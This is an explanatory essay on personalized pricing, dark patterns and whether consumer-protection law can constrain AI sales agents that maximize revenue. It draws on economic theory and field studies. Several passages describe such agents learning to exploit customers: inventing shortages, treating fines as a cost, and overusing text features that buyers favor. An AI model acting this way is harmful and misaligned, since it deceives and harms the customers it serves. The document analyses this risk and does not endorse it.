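# Can legal tests for unfair personalized pricing and dark patterns constrain revenue-maximizing AI agents?

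## What is exploitative personalization, and what would it mean to forbid it to an AI agent?

Online sellers can use software to tailor prices, offers and page designs to each visitor, based on what they know about that person. Personalized pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing on the basis of data about them. A dark pattern is an interface or message design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. "Exploitative personalization" is a loose name for either practice when the seller uses what it knows about customers against them. Plenty of personalization is harmless or even welcome, such as a student discount, which depends on a fact about the buyer. Lawmakers and regulators in the European Union, the United States and China have written tests for telling the unfair cases from the rest, which courts and enforcement agencies are meant to apply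 to companies. Companies can now leave decisions about prices, offers and design to software that learns whatever brings in the most revenue. Whether the same tests can serve as instructions to that software is a separate and difficult question.

### Prices, surplus and page designs

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, gives examples of personalized pricing in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). In one, a grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data show several children in the household. In another, a hotel raises its rate for a traveler because its data suggest the traveler is going to a funeral. In a third, a retailer charges more for a home-security camera because court filings identify the customer as a recent crime victim. In each case, the seller has data that reveal how badly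 the customer needs the product or service.

Under dynamic pricing, by contrast, prices change with time, supply or demand but are the same for everyone at a given moment. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, gives the example of two airline passengers in neighboring seats who paid very different fares because one booked early. Anyone else who booked at that moment would have paid the early fare too. MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*, a 2026 legislative update, notes that policy circles use "dynamic", "surge", "algorithmic" and "surveillance" pricing interchangeably, although lawmakers mainly worry about individual prices based on personal data. "Surveillance pricing" is the usual American political term for that practice.

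Two ideas from economics explain why a seller would personalize prices. A person's willingness to pay is the highest price at which they would still buy. A traveler who would give up to $6 for a sandwich before a long train journey has a willingness to pay of $6. Consumer surplus is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price, so at a price of $4 the traveler keeps $2 of surplus. The consultancy Oxera gives the textbook version, which adds up these differences across all consumers. A monopolist that knew everyone's willingness to pay could charge each person exactly that amount and leave them no surplus. Economists call this perfect, or first-degree, price discrimination. The OECD treats it as a special case, since a firm ordinarily only estimates willingness to pay and charges some share of the estimate. The FTC likewise calls the perfect case theoretical, because real sellers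 guess imperfectly and most have competitors. Only evidence can show how customers fare under the imperfect version and how common it is. The FTC wrote in August 2026 that nobody understands the extent of the practice well, and by October, in *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry* (2026), it was ordering nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to supply information about it.

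Dark patterns work on the decision and may leave the price alone. The everyday case is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to end. Harry Brignull, a designer of user interfaces, coined the term in 2010, and McSpedden-Brown (2022), in *Dark commercial patterns*, a report for the OECD, collected the varieties under seven headings:

- forced action, such as demanding more personal data than the customer wants to give;
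- interface interference, such as making the option that suits the seller the most prominent one;
- nagging, or repeated requests to change a setting;
- obstruction, such as making a service hard to cancel;
- sneaking, such as adding compulsory charges at the last step;
- social proof, such as notices about what other customers are buying;
- urgency, such as a countdown to the end of a deal.

The report's working definition of dark patterns covers practices that "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice". According to the report, the resulting harm may be difficult or impossible to measure, which will matter to anyone who wants to program a limit on it. A dark pattern can be the same for every visitor, and it becomes personalized when software picks the pattern that works on a particular person. In 2022 McSpedden-Brown found no evidence that this was common, but warned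 that more data and machine learning might make it more common.

### Software that learns to sell

A revenue-optimizing agent is software that chooses prices, offers or messages to maximize a seller's revenue. The simplest kind is a pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error how likely people are to buy at each price. It posts a price, records whether the visitor bought, and updates its estimates. Most of the time it posts the price with the highest estimated revenue, but it occasionally tries another to learn more. Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) cites the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which used it for dynamic pricing on a large scale.

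The software can run the same loop on offers and page designs. It shows two versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the one that earns more. McSpedden-Brown lists this capacity for repeated experiments among the reasons to worry more about dark patterns online than about similar tricks in shops. Presentation can affect demand as much as price does. In a field experiment by Bertrand and colleagues (2010), a lender mailed loan offers to more than 50,000 former clients and randomly varied the interest rate and the letter's content. Showing one example loan instead of four increased demand as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points.

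A language-model agent acts by writing or talking. A sales agent answers questions and recommends products. A retention agent deals with customers who want to cancel, and may offer them a discount, ask for their reasons or remind them of what they would lose. Either agent can use any sentence the model can produce, and no designer has reviewed most of those sentences. Sellers can also train such models on results. Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one to write advertisements, using past advertising performance as the reward, and tested it for ten weeks with nearly 35,000 advertisers. Its advertisements drew 6.7% more clicks than those of a model that had only learned to imitate existing advertisements.

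*Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines these forms. A language model writes the advertisement, an algorithm sets the price, and both learn from whether the buyer bought. In a simulation fitted to real marketplace listings, training the language model raised expected revenue by 5.81%. In one of the paper's artificial markets, the gain was 55.96%, all of it because the model made more frequent use of a single text feature that the simulated buyers were programmed to favor.

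An AI agent trained to maximize revenue can learn to exploit customers even though nobody instructs it to. The training feedback records a sale at a given price the same way whether it followed a helpful explanation or an invented shortage. If the invented shortage sells better, training will favor it unless something other than revenue constrains the agent.

### The agent's problem, in words and symbols

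In words, the problem is to find the way of choosing prices, pages and messages that brings in the most revenue on average, out of all the ways that respect certain limits. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, y_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i, \qquad i=1,\dots,m$$

The policy *π* is the rule the agent uses to turn observed data into a choice. For shopper number *t*, *sₜ* is the observed data, *aₜ* is the price, page or message the agent chooses, *pₜ* is the price within that choice, and *yₜ* is 1 if the shopper buys and 0 if not. 𝔼 is an average over chance. Each *cᵢ* measures something the agent must limit, such as false statements, with each one counting as 1 and each true statement as 0, and *dᵢ* is the ceiling on the total. The revenue term follows Barro and colleagues. The limits follow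 the standard formulation in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025), which also allows later rewards to count for less.

The ceilings in this formula apply to averages. With *d* = 1 and 100 conversations, an agent that lies in one of them complies. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the limit holds at every step. They say it is challenging for learning and that engineers often enforce it with a separate filter that blocks forbidden actions. A law that penalizes each violation resembles the stricter version. For example, under the New York City bill described in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), the city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation.

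Training methods often turn a limit into a penalty by subtracting *λc* from the reward, where *λ* sets the penalty per violation. They raise *λ* for as long as violations exceed the ceiling. A statutory fine also penalizes violations, but its amount is fixed. Suppose an unlawful overcharge brings in $10 and the authority catches one violation in 200. The expected cost of a $1,000 fine is then $5, so an agent that treats fines as just another expense will overcharge.

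A small example will make the rest of the discussion easier to follow. A seller offers a subscription that costs nothing to supply, so that revenue and profit are the same. There are 100 shoppers. Sixty of them are willing to pay $10 and forty are willing to pay $20, and each buys one subscription if the price is no higher than that. Writing *vᵢ* for the willingness to pay of shopper *i* and *pᵢ* for the price that this shopper sees, the seller's revenue is

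$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,p_i \le v_i\,]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the shopper buys and 0 otherwise. The agent cannot observe *vᵢ*. It has data that hint at it, such as the shopper's device, past purchases or time spent on the page. It may also control the wording of the offer and the route to cancellation, and with them whether a shopper buys or stays for reasons other than the price.

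### Objectives, constraints, specifications and statutes

An objective is the quantity the agent tries to maximize, which here is revenue. A constraint is a condition the agent must meet however much revenue it loses by doing so. Barro and colleagues add a penalty to their objective for text that drifts far from what the original language model would have written. The penalty protects the fluency of the advertisements, but it is not a constraint, because a large enough gain in revenue can outweigh it. A specification is a statement of what the agent may and may not do, precise enough to train, program or test against. It will usually contain constraints, but it also has to settle which facts count and who measures them. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) separate specifying how an AI system should act from ensuring that it complies, and they propose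 law as a source of specifications. On their account, a legally aligned system would not make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, whether or not the law on fraud formally applies to software.

Legal tests are attractive because legislatures have an authority to settle such matters that software companies lack. But a law written for judges can fail in each of the three roles. As an objective, it gives an algorithm no quantity to increase, because a court only rules a practice unfair or not, usually long after the event. As a constraint, it may be impossible to compute, because the function *c* in the formula must return a number when the agent acts, based on what the agent observes and does. A legal test may depend on what a reasonable consumer would have expected, which appears in neither *sₜ* nor *aₜ*.

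The prohibition may be too imprecise to serve as a specification, and there is some evidence for this from a study of similar written rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) took 56 rules from the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude and asked five language models whether particular responses complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. Telling all the models to read a rule in the same way, for instance narrowly or according to its purpose, reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. The figure does not predict how much models would disagree about consumer law, because some of these principles are vaguer than most statutes ("indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" is one) and the models were fairly small ones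 that newer systems have surpassed. Even if better models agreed with one another, a court might not agree with them.

Laws are often deliberately vague, as He and colleagues point out, because a broad standard can adapt to cases nobody foresaw. Legal systems can tolerate this because precedent, appeals and agency guidance narrow the meaning over time. A selling agent may make a million decisions before a court examines one, and in the meantime its training determines what "unfair" means in practice. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a penumbra of uncertain cases around every rule, where judges must use discretion. *Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that even in these cases a computer can verify part of the legal reasoning, such as whether an argument has addressed every factor the law requires. But this checks only the reasoning, so a seller could pass with a careful memorandum defending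 a bad price.

Some of the difficulty remains even when the rule is clear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australian commentators think only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that provisions calling for judgment need a human decision-maker. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a language model drafted code from English rules, and three of the four translations that passed acceptance had silent errors of meaning. Kolt and colleagues add that concepts built around people, especially intent, may not suit AI systems. For example, if a rule forbids *knowingly* taking advantage of a customer, it is unclear what in a pricing algorithm would count as knowing.

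### Four kinds of legal test

These problems affect some laws on personalized prices and dark patterns much more than others, and it helps to sort the laws by what they require of the seller.

A seller satisfies a *disclosure rule* by telling the customer that a price is personalized. According to Technology Law's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup*, New York's 2025 law requires a notice whenever personal data led to any difference in price. In the example, the agent could show the 100 shoppers any prices at all, as long as the notice appeared.

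A *data-use rule* forbids basing a price or offer on certain data. Maryland prohibits food retailers from using personal consumer data to set individual prices, according to MultiState. Such a rule would take away the agent's evidence about *vᵢ*, but perhaps only some of it, because software can infer forbidden data from permitted data that acts as a proxy.

A *price-comparison rule* compares one customer's price with another's or with a standard price. Connecticut's 2026 privacy amendments, which Technology Law also describes, contain one within a disclosure rule that requires the seller to give notice when a device using personal data has *increased* the price. To apply it, the agent needs a baseline price to compare with its own. If one shopper sees $10 and another sees $20, either the second is paying a surcharge or the first is getting a discount, and the revenue formula doesn't determine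 which.

An *effect test* depends on what a practice does to people, such as distorting their choice or injuring them. Under the US statute that the FTC enforces, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. To apply this test to the 100 shoppers, the agent would need to know what each one understood about the offer, what alternatives they had, and how to weigh one shopper's loss against another's gain, none of which the example includes.

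## Does personalized pricing leave consumers worse off?

In theory, personalized pricing can leave consumers better or worse off, and the running example can produce both results. In the original market, sixty shoppers are willing to pay $10 and forty are willing to pay $20. A seller restricted to one price would choose $10, which earns $1,000, over $20, which earns $800. The forty high payers would each pay $10 less than they were willing to, so consumer surplus would be $400. An agent that knew what each shopper was willing to pay would charge the sixty $10 and the forty $20. Revenue would rise to $1,400 and consumer surplus would fall to zero. The sixty would pay the same as before and the forty would each pay $10 more, so personalization would move $400 from shoppers to the seller.

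If the numbers are reversed, so that forty shoppers are willing to pay $10 and sixty are willing to pay $20, the best single price is $20, which earns $1,200. The sixty buyers pay all that the subscription is worth to them and the other forty don't buy, so consumer surplus is zero. A noisy signal, such as the shopper's type of phone, might then let the agent divide the shoppers into two groups, one with all forty low payers and thirty of the high payers, and the other with the remaining thirty high payers. In the first group, a price of $10 earns $700 and a price of $20 earns $600, so the agent charges $10. It charges the second group $20. Revenue is now $1,300, all 100 shoppers buy, and consumer surplus is $300.

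That $300 goes entirely to high payers whom the signal misclassified as low payers. The forty people who previously didn't buy now pay the most they are willing to pay, so they get no surplus. With a perfect signal, the agent's revenue would reach $1,600 and consumer surplus would return to zero, the same as when the agent had no information about consumers.

A noisy signal can also hurt shoppers. If a signal in the original market groups all 40 high payers with 39 of the low payers, a price of $20 earns $800 from that group and a price of $10 earns $790. The agent therefore charges the group $20, and the 39 low payers don't buy. The remaining 21 low payers see $10. The seller's revenue rises by only $10, to $1,010, while shoppers lose their entire $400 surplus.

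| Market | What the agent knows | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (60 at $10, 40 at $20) | Nothing: one price of $10 | $1,000 | $400 | 100 |
| Original | Noisy signal | $1,010 | $0 | 61 |
| Original | Everything | $1,400 | $0 | 100 |
| Reversed (40 at $10, 60 at $20) | Nothing: one price of $20 | $1,200 | $0 | 60 |
| Reversed | Noisy signal | $1,300 | $300 | 100 |
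| Reversed | Everything | $1,600 | $0 | 100 |

### The surplus triangle

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every result that a monopolist's personalization could have. Three limits are obvious. Consumers cannot end up with negative surplus, because they would refuse to buy. The seller cannot earn less than it would with its best single price, because it could always ignore the data. And the two sides together cannot get more than the purchases are worth. In symbols:

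$$CS \ge 0, \qquad PS \ge \pi^{*}, \qquad CS + PS \le W$$

Here *CS* is consumer surplus, *PS* is the seller's profit, *π\** is the profit from the best single price, and *W* is the value of all the purchases worth making, minus the cost of supplying them. On a graph of profit against consumer surplus, these limits enclose a triangle. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that for every point in the triangle, some way of dividing the customers into groups leads a profit-maximizing seller to exactly that point.

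The proof shows how to divide shoppers in the way that is best for them. The first group contains everyone with the lowest willingness to pay, plus enough higher payers that the low price and the seller's old single price would earn the same from the group. The remaining shoppers are then divided the same way. In the reversed market, the first group would contain forty low payers and forty high payers, and either price would earn $800 from it. If the seller picks $10 for that group, shoppers keep $400 and the seller earns $1,200 in total, the same as it earned without data. Moving one high payer out of the group makes $10 the more profitable price, and shoppers still keep $390.

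The triangle implies that a monopolist's personalization can raise total consumer surplus only if the single price was excluding people who value the product at more than it costs to supply. Everyone in the original market already buys at $10, so no use of data could raise shoppers' surplus above $400. In the reversed market, shoppers get no surplus at the single price, so personalization could not reduce it. Most real markets lie between these extremes.

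The theorem describes what is possible, but an agent that maximizes revenue has no reason to choose the corner that is best for consumers. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that gives its data to sellers in the form that helps consumers most. Even that company would have to put people with the same willingness to pay into different groups at random, and shoppers would still have a reason to conceal what they would pay. A company that sold its data would want to sell as much of it as possible. Later work has also made the best outcome for consumers look harder to achieve, even for a benevolent company. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller*, show that when only the seller knows its costs, that outcome may be out of reach. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, fixes only the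 range of possible values and looks for the largest consumer surplus that any market could produce. If values can lie anywhere up to $20, that maximum is $20/*e*, or about $7.36 per shopper, and a single price is enough to reach it.

### Competitors with data of their own

The seller in the example has no competitor. Suppose it gets one, and a shopper who values the seller's subscription at $20 values the rival's at $17. If both firms know this and neither has any costs, the rival will cut its price almost to zero to win the shopper, who would get almost $17 of surplus from buying there. The seller must match that, so it can charge no more than about $3. A shopper who also values the seller's subscription at $20 but has no use for the rival's still pays $20.

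Economists long relied on a model from 1988 in which this effect helps all consumers. Consumers are spread evenly along a line with one firm at each end, and the closer they are to a firm, the more they prefer its product. If each firm must charge everyone the same price, both charge 1. With personalized prices, a consumer at distance *x* from the nearer firm pays 1 − 2*x*, which is never more than 1. Rhodes and Zhou (2024) show in *Personalized Pricing and Competition* how much this result depends on the model's assumptions. If more consumers are bunched in the middle of the line, the firms' single price drops below 1, and consumers near the ends, who strongly prefer one product, pay more under personalized pricing than under the single price.

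In the general model, which allows any number of firms, the total effect depends mainly on how many people buy at all. If everyone would buy even when each firm charges all customers the same price, personalization lowers profits and benefits consumers overall, under a technical condition on how preferences are spread. If many people would not buy, perhaps because the product is expensive to make, the effect can reverse. For example, if both firms' costs rise from zero to $5, the personalized price for the shopper with the $20 and $17 valuations rises from $3 to $8. The shopper bears the whole increase, whereas firms charging a single price would absorb some of it. If costs rise to $18, the rival can no longer serve this shopper at a profit, so the seller can charge the full $20.

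Consumers can be worse off when only some firms have the data than when all or none do. This is a realistic concern where one platform holds years of purchase histories and its competitors do not. Rhodes and Zhou suggest that consumers may then be better off if the law makes the firm with the data share it or stops that firm from personalizing prices. They also find that if new firms can enter freely, personalization attracts the efficient number of them and consumers gain in the long run. These results all assume that firms with data know each customer's preferences perfectly.

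### Estimates from real customers

The best-known field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charges employers a monthly fee. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports two experiments run with the company in 2015. In the first, 7,867 newly registered small employers each saw one of ten monthly prices, chosen at random, between $19 and $399. Demand was not very sensitive to price, as doubling the usual $99 reduced the share who bought by only a quarter. Dubé and Misra then estimated how each employer would respond to price, using details from its registration form such as its state, the category of job and the benefits it offered.

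According to the estimates, the best single price was $327. The best personalized prices ran from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277, and 63% of the employers would have paid less than $327. Per prospective customer, personalized pricing raised expected revenue by 19%, from $39.01 to $46.57, and reduced consumer surplus by 25%, from about $95 to about $71. The employers lost roughly three dollars for every extra dollar of company revenue.

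Most of this loss came from very high prices, which the company was unwilling to charge. Its managers set a ceiling of $499, which reduced the loss of consumer surplus to 2% and still left revenue 8% above the single-price level. This crude cap removed nearly all the harm and let the seller keep a little under half of its gain. The size of the uncapped loss is uncertain, though, because about a quarter of the recommended prices were higher than any price in the experiment.

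The second experiment offered new customers $99, $249 or a personalized price of up to $499. Personalized prices brought in $41.59 per prospective customer and the $249 price brought in $37.79, close to what the model had predicted. The difference just missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.069). No experiment can measure surplus directly, so the welfare figures still come from the estimated demand.

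These results also depend heavily on the baseline. Before the experiments everyone paid $99, and no personalized price was lower, so nobody gained compared with what customers had been paying. ZipRecruiter later adopted $249 as its standard price, and capped personalization lowered surplus by 11% compared with that price. Dubé and Misra prefer to compare with $327 because they expect any maturing company to find its most profitable single price eventually. A revenue-maximizing agent barred from personalizing would probably find it too.

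Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied riders who book taxis through the Liftago app in Prague. Drivers bid for each trip, and the rider chooses among offers with different prices and waiting times. The researchers used data on 1.9 million requests to estimate how much individual riders would pay to wait less, then simulated what would happen if the platform set the prices itself. In the simulation, personalized prices lowered total consumer surplus by 2.5% compared with platform prices that ignored who the rider was, although 62.5% of riders were better off. The losses fell on the riders who cared least about price.

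Consumers lost much more when the platform replaced the existing auction with prices it set itself. Even without any personal data, this reduced consumer surplus by 36%. The simulations also tested a menu that offered every rider the same terms and charged more for faster pickups. This menu earned the platform about two-thirds of the extra profit it could have made by knowing each rider's impatience. A ban on personalized prices would still allow that menu, and it would not prevent the larger loss from the platform's control over prices.

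In both studies, most customers paid less under personalized pricing, but customers as a whole lost. Personalization would therefore pass a test based on how many customers gained but fail one based on their combined gains and losses in dollars.

Despite public anger over personalized pricing in China, evidence of its effects there is thin. The University of Illinois has described a field experiment on a Chinese shopping platform with more than 50 million active users, in which nine large stores used an algorithm to personalize discounts and two did not. Revenue and customer satisfaction both rose. But satisfaction doesn't measure consumer surplus, the comparison group had only two stores, and customers may like a discount without knowing that others got a bigger one. *Market Formation, Pricing, and Revenue Sharing in Ride Hailing Services* used data from China's largest ride-hailing platform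 and found that surge pricing benefited both riders and drivers. Surge pricing is dynamic rather than personalized, however, so this result is little evidence of how charging two riders differently for the same trip would affect them.

Experiments like ZipRecruiter's need a company's cooperation, but sometimes prices and quantities alone can show whether consumers gained or lost. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, consider an observer who sees how much a monopolist sold at a single price and then at several personalized prices. Consumers gained if every new price is at or below the old one, and lost if every new price is at or above it. It is harder to tell when some new prices are higher and others are lower.

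Suppose a seller with no costs used to sell 100 units at $10 and now sells 80 at $8 to one group and 35 at $12 to another. The group paying $12 brings in $420. If $12 is the most profitable price for that group, at most 42 of its members would have bought at $10, since otherwise the seller would have earned more by charging them $10. So at least 58 of the old buyers are in the group that now pays $8, and together they save at least $116. The other group loses at most 42 times $2, or $84. Consumers overall must therefore have gained at least $32, and the exact formula raises this minimum to about $39.

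The method assumes that the seller chose the most profitable prices both times and that demand did not change in between. The first assumption is more plausible for a well-trained revenue-optimizing agent than for most human managers. Thereze and Vaidya propose the method as a screening tool for regulators, who could then investigate the cases it does not resolve.

### Who pays less

The usual defense of personalized pricing is that the lower prices go to people who need them. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that price-sensitive customers often have lower incomes and that a dollar saved is worth more to them. Colorado governor Jared Polis has raised a similar worry about lost discounts. In China, *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径* (Jiao Haitao 焦海涛, 2025), an antitrust law article on algorithmic personalized pricing, points out that sellers may extract more from some consumers,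 but people with a low willingness to pay can then afford the product. Jiao therefore opposes a blanket ban.

Economists can put this argument into numbers by giving more weight to customers who have little surplus. Dubé and Misra use the formula

$$S_r = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}$$

where *Vᵢ* is the surplus of customer *i*, *N* is the number of customers, and *r* expresses how much inequality matters. With *r* = 1 this is the ordinary average, which fell by 25%. As *r* approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, which rose by 1%. With *r* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to the smallest values, and it rose by 39%. The two pricing systems come out equal at *r* = 0.06. An agent with a demand model could compute this quantity for any *r*, but no amount of sales data will tell it which *r* is right.

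The formula favors customers with little surplus, who are not necessarily poor. At ZipRecruiter, low-surplus customers and those with fewer resources were roughly the same group, since employers who were charged less tended to be smaller, with about ten employees instead of twenty. But among households, willingness to pay can also rise with need. The FTC's hypothetical parent and funeral-goer pay more because they have little choice, and nothing suggests they are rich.

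The reversed market shows another weakness in the argument. Access benefits low payers only if they pay less than the product is worth to them. The forty previously excluded shoppers gained access to the subscription but were no better off, because they paid all it was worth to them. The better an agent estimates willingness to pay, the more often this will happen.

Rules against discriminatory pricing also redistribute. In the model in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025), they leave consumers as a group with some surplus. The gains go to buyers in the middle of the range of willingness to pay. Sellers still charge the buyers willing to pay the most their full limit, and stop serving some of those willing to pay the least.

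### Paying for a mistake

The discussion so far has treated willingness to pay as a measure of what the product is worth to the buyer. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, argues that this is often wrong. He gives the example of a health club with two customers who have the same tastes and will both go about once a month. One expects this, but the other expects to go every week and so will pay more for membership. A seller that charges each person their full willingness to pay will charge the second customer more because of this mistake.

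Let *v̂ᵢ* be what shopper *i* believes the product is worth and *uᵢ* what it is really worth to that shopper. The decision to buy depends on *v̂ᵢ*, but the benefit depends on *uᵢ*, so true consumer surplus is

$$CS = \sum_{i=1}^{100} (u_i - p_i)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,p_i \le \hat v_i\,]$$

Suppose that twenty of the forty high payers in the original market overrate the subscription. They would pay $20, but it is worth only $12 to them. At the single price of $10, the twenty well-informed high payers gain $10 each and the twenty mistaken ones gain $2 each, so true surplus is $240. Under perfect personalization, the well-informed high payers gain nothing and the mistaken ones lose $8 each. True surplus falls to minus $160, so these shoppers as a group would have been better off not buying the subscription.

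The sales records are the same as before, so an economist who estimated surplus from them would still get $400 at the single price and zero under personalization. Purchase records show only *v̂ᵢ*, which also limits the estimates for ZipRecruiter and Prague. The agent has the same limitation because it learns who will pay $20 but not why.

Mistakes also weaken the best economic argument for personalization, that it brings in buyers whom a single price would exclude. In the reversed market, suppose a subscription costs $5 to supply and one of the excluded shoppers would pay $10 for it, though it's really worth only $4 to them. At a single price of $20, this shopper doesn't buy. At a personalized price of $10, the shopper buys and loses $6 while the seller makes $5, so together they are $1 worse off. In the standard account, as Bar-Gill notes, a government could let sellers personalize prices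 and correct the distribution through taxes, but taxes can't recover the $1 lost on this sale.

Bar-Gill's proposed remedies are also personalized. A regulator could cap each customer's price to cancel the effect of the mistake, or require the seller to tell customers how much they would personally benefit. In the example, a cap of $12 for the twenty mistaken shoppers would raise their total surplus from minus $160 to zero, but setting that cap requires knowing that the product is worth $12 to each of them.

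The main objection to this approach is that no real data set records what a subscription is worth to the consumer, which the example simply stipulates. Usage is the obvious substitute, but it is ambiguous. Someone who joins a gym and rarely goes may have misjudged their own habits, may have made a reasonable prediction and then fallen ill, or may have been happy to pay for the option of going. And if a regulator may overrule what people were willing to pay whenever their later behavior looks unwise, it is hard to say where that power stops. Personalized pricing can also help consumers who make the opposite mistake. A shopper who underrates a product may get a lower price and buy something they would otherwise have wrongly passed up.

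Economists have made some progress on a narrower error, where shoppers overlook some of the available products. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows that if the set of products a shopper considers stays the same when prices change, purchases look like those of a fully attentive shopper, and the usual welfare calculation is still correct. If a price change also alters what people consider, the data give only upper and lower bounds. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) likewise needs an additional assumption about attention to separate people's best choices from the noise in their behavior.

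These results are least useful where an agent controls both the price and the page, because what it puts at the top changes what people consider. They also do not cover the gym member, who looked at the right product but overrated it. Researchers can establish a mistake more easily when the seller caused it, because they can compare people who saw a misleading page with people who saw a plain one.

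### How common is it?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often sellers personalize prices. The largest early audit, published in 2014, compared what 300 real users saw on 16 shopping and travel websites. According to Bar-Gill, it found personalization on four general retailers and five travel sites, with prices sometimes differing by hundreds of dollars. Rhodes and Zhou describe the finding more cautiously as "some form of personalization", and note that sites can also steer some people toward expensive products by showing them the same products in a different order. Bar-Gill also reports that Amazon, Staples and the game store Steam varied prices by location, by as much as 166%. A price that depends only on a delivery address uses very little personal data.

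*Personalised Pricing* (2025) traces reported cases back to Amazon in 2000, when the company said its price differences were random tests. Two people can see different prices at the same moment without anyone having used data about them, so a price difference alone doesn't show that a price was personalized. The same difficulty arises with recent price tests on the grocery-delivery service Instacart.

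Complaints about personalized pricing are much easier to find than measurements of its effects. In a 2019 Beijing Consumer Association survey reported by Sixth Tone, 88% of respondents thought that "big data backstabbing", which usually means charging loyal customers more, was common, and 57% said that it had happened to them. A customer who sees a higher price than a friend does may be right to suspect this, but the price may also have changed between their searches, or the friend may have received a new-user discount. By contrast, in an experiment described in *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025), a machine-learning algorithm assigned coupons worth between 10% and 20%, and the results suggest that it gave the better ones to engaged customers who had redeemed more coupons in the past.

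American state legislators are proposing laws before better figures are available. The Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) counts more than 40 state bills on surveillance and dynamic pricing in 2026 alone. Firms have a clear financial incentive to personalize prices. Besides the 19% gain at ZipRecruiter, a study that Rhodes and Zhou cite estimated that personalizing prices with detailed web-browsing data could have raised Netflix's profit by about 13%, while using demographic data would have raised it hardly at all.

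Sellers who personalize prices have good reasons to hide it. Many send personal discounts by email or through an app and keep the list price the same for everyone, so an outsider who checks the website sees nothing unusual. Others briefly change the price for all visitors when a particular customer is likely to be looking. The studies of ZipRecruiter and Liftago could measure the effects on customers because they used the companies' own records.

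## How much do dark patterns cost the people they steer?

Dark patterns are common online. Strahilevitz (2022) notes in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a set of slides for California's privacy regulator, that this suggests they work but doesn't prove it. Experiments provide better evidence.

### Sign-ups and fees

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested dark patterns on large samples of American adults. Participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and then saw an offer of identity-theft protection. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which labeled acceptance as the recommended option and made anyone who wanted to refuse go through further screens. A third group saw an aggressive version, which added compulsory pages about identity theft and a confusing final question. The acceptance rate was 11.3% in the first group, 25.8%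 in the second and 41.9% in the third. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed that their own money was at stake, although nobody paid and the researchers told them the truth afterwards.

The aggressive version made many participants angry, but the mild one didn't. A seller that wants repeat business would therefore have reason to prefer the mild version, which still more than doubled sign-ups. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version. When the page used dark patterns, the price of the service made no measurable difference to how many people accepted. Normally a seller that raises its price loses some buyers, which is the main limit on a revenue-maximizing price. If a page design removes that limit, the agent has little reason not to charge more.

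Some dark patterns have very little effect. In a second study, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual techniques and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while "act now" messages didn't increase sales. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found a similar ranking for cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly changed the banners they saw. Hiding the other options behind an extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual changes had smaller ones. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern, so a high acceptance rate alone is poor evidence of manipulation.

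The largest test took place in 2015 on StubHub, a ticket resale site, and involved several million people. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) describes how the site showed some users the full price from the start and showed others a lower price that left out mandatory fees of roughly 15% until a later stage. Those who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase, which implies that their average purchase was about 6% larger. This was partly because people picked better tickets when they couldn't see the full price, which accounts for at least 28% of the difference in revenue. After the test, StubHub switched all its users to late fees.

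### Why extra sales are not yet a measure of harm

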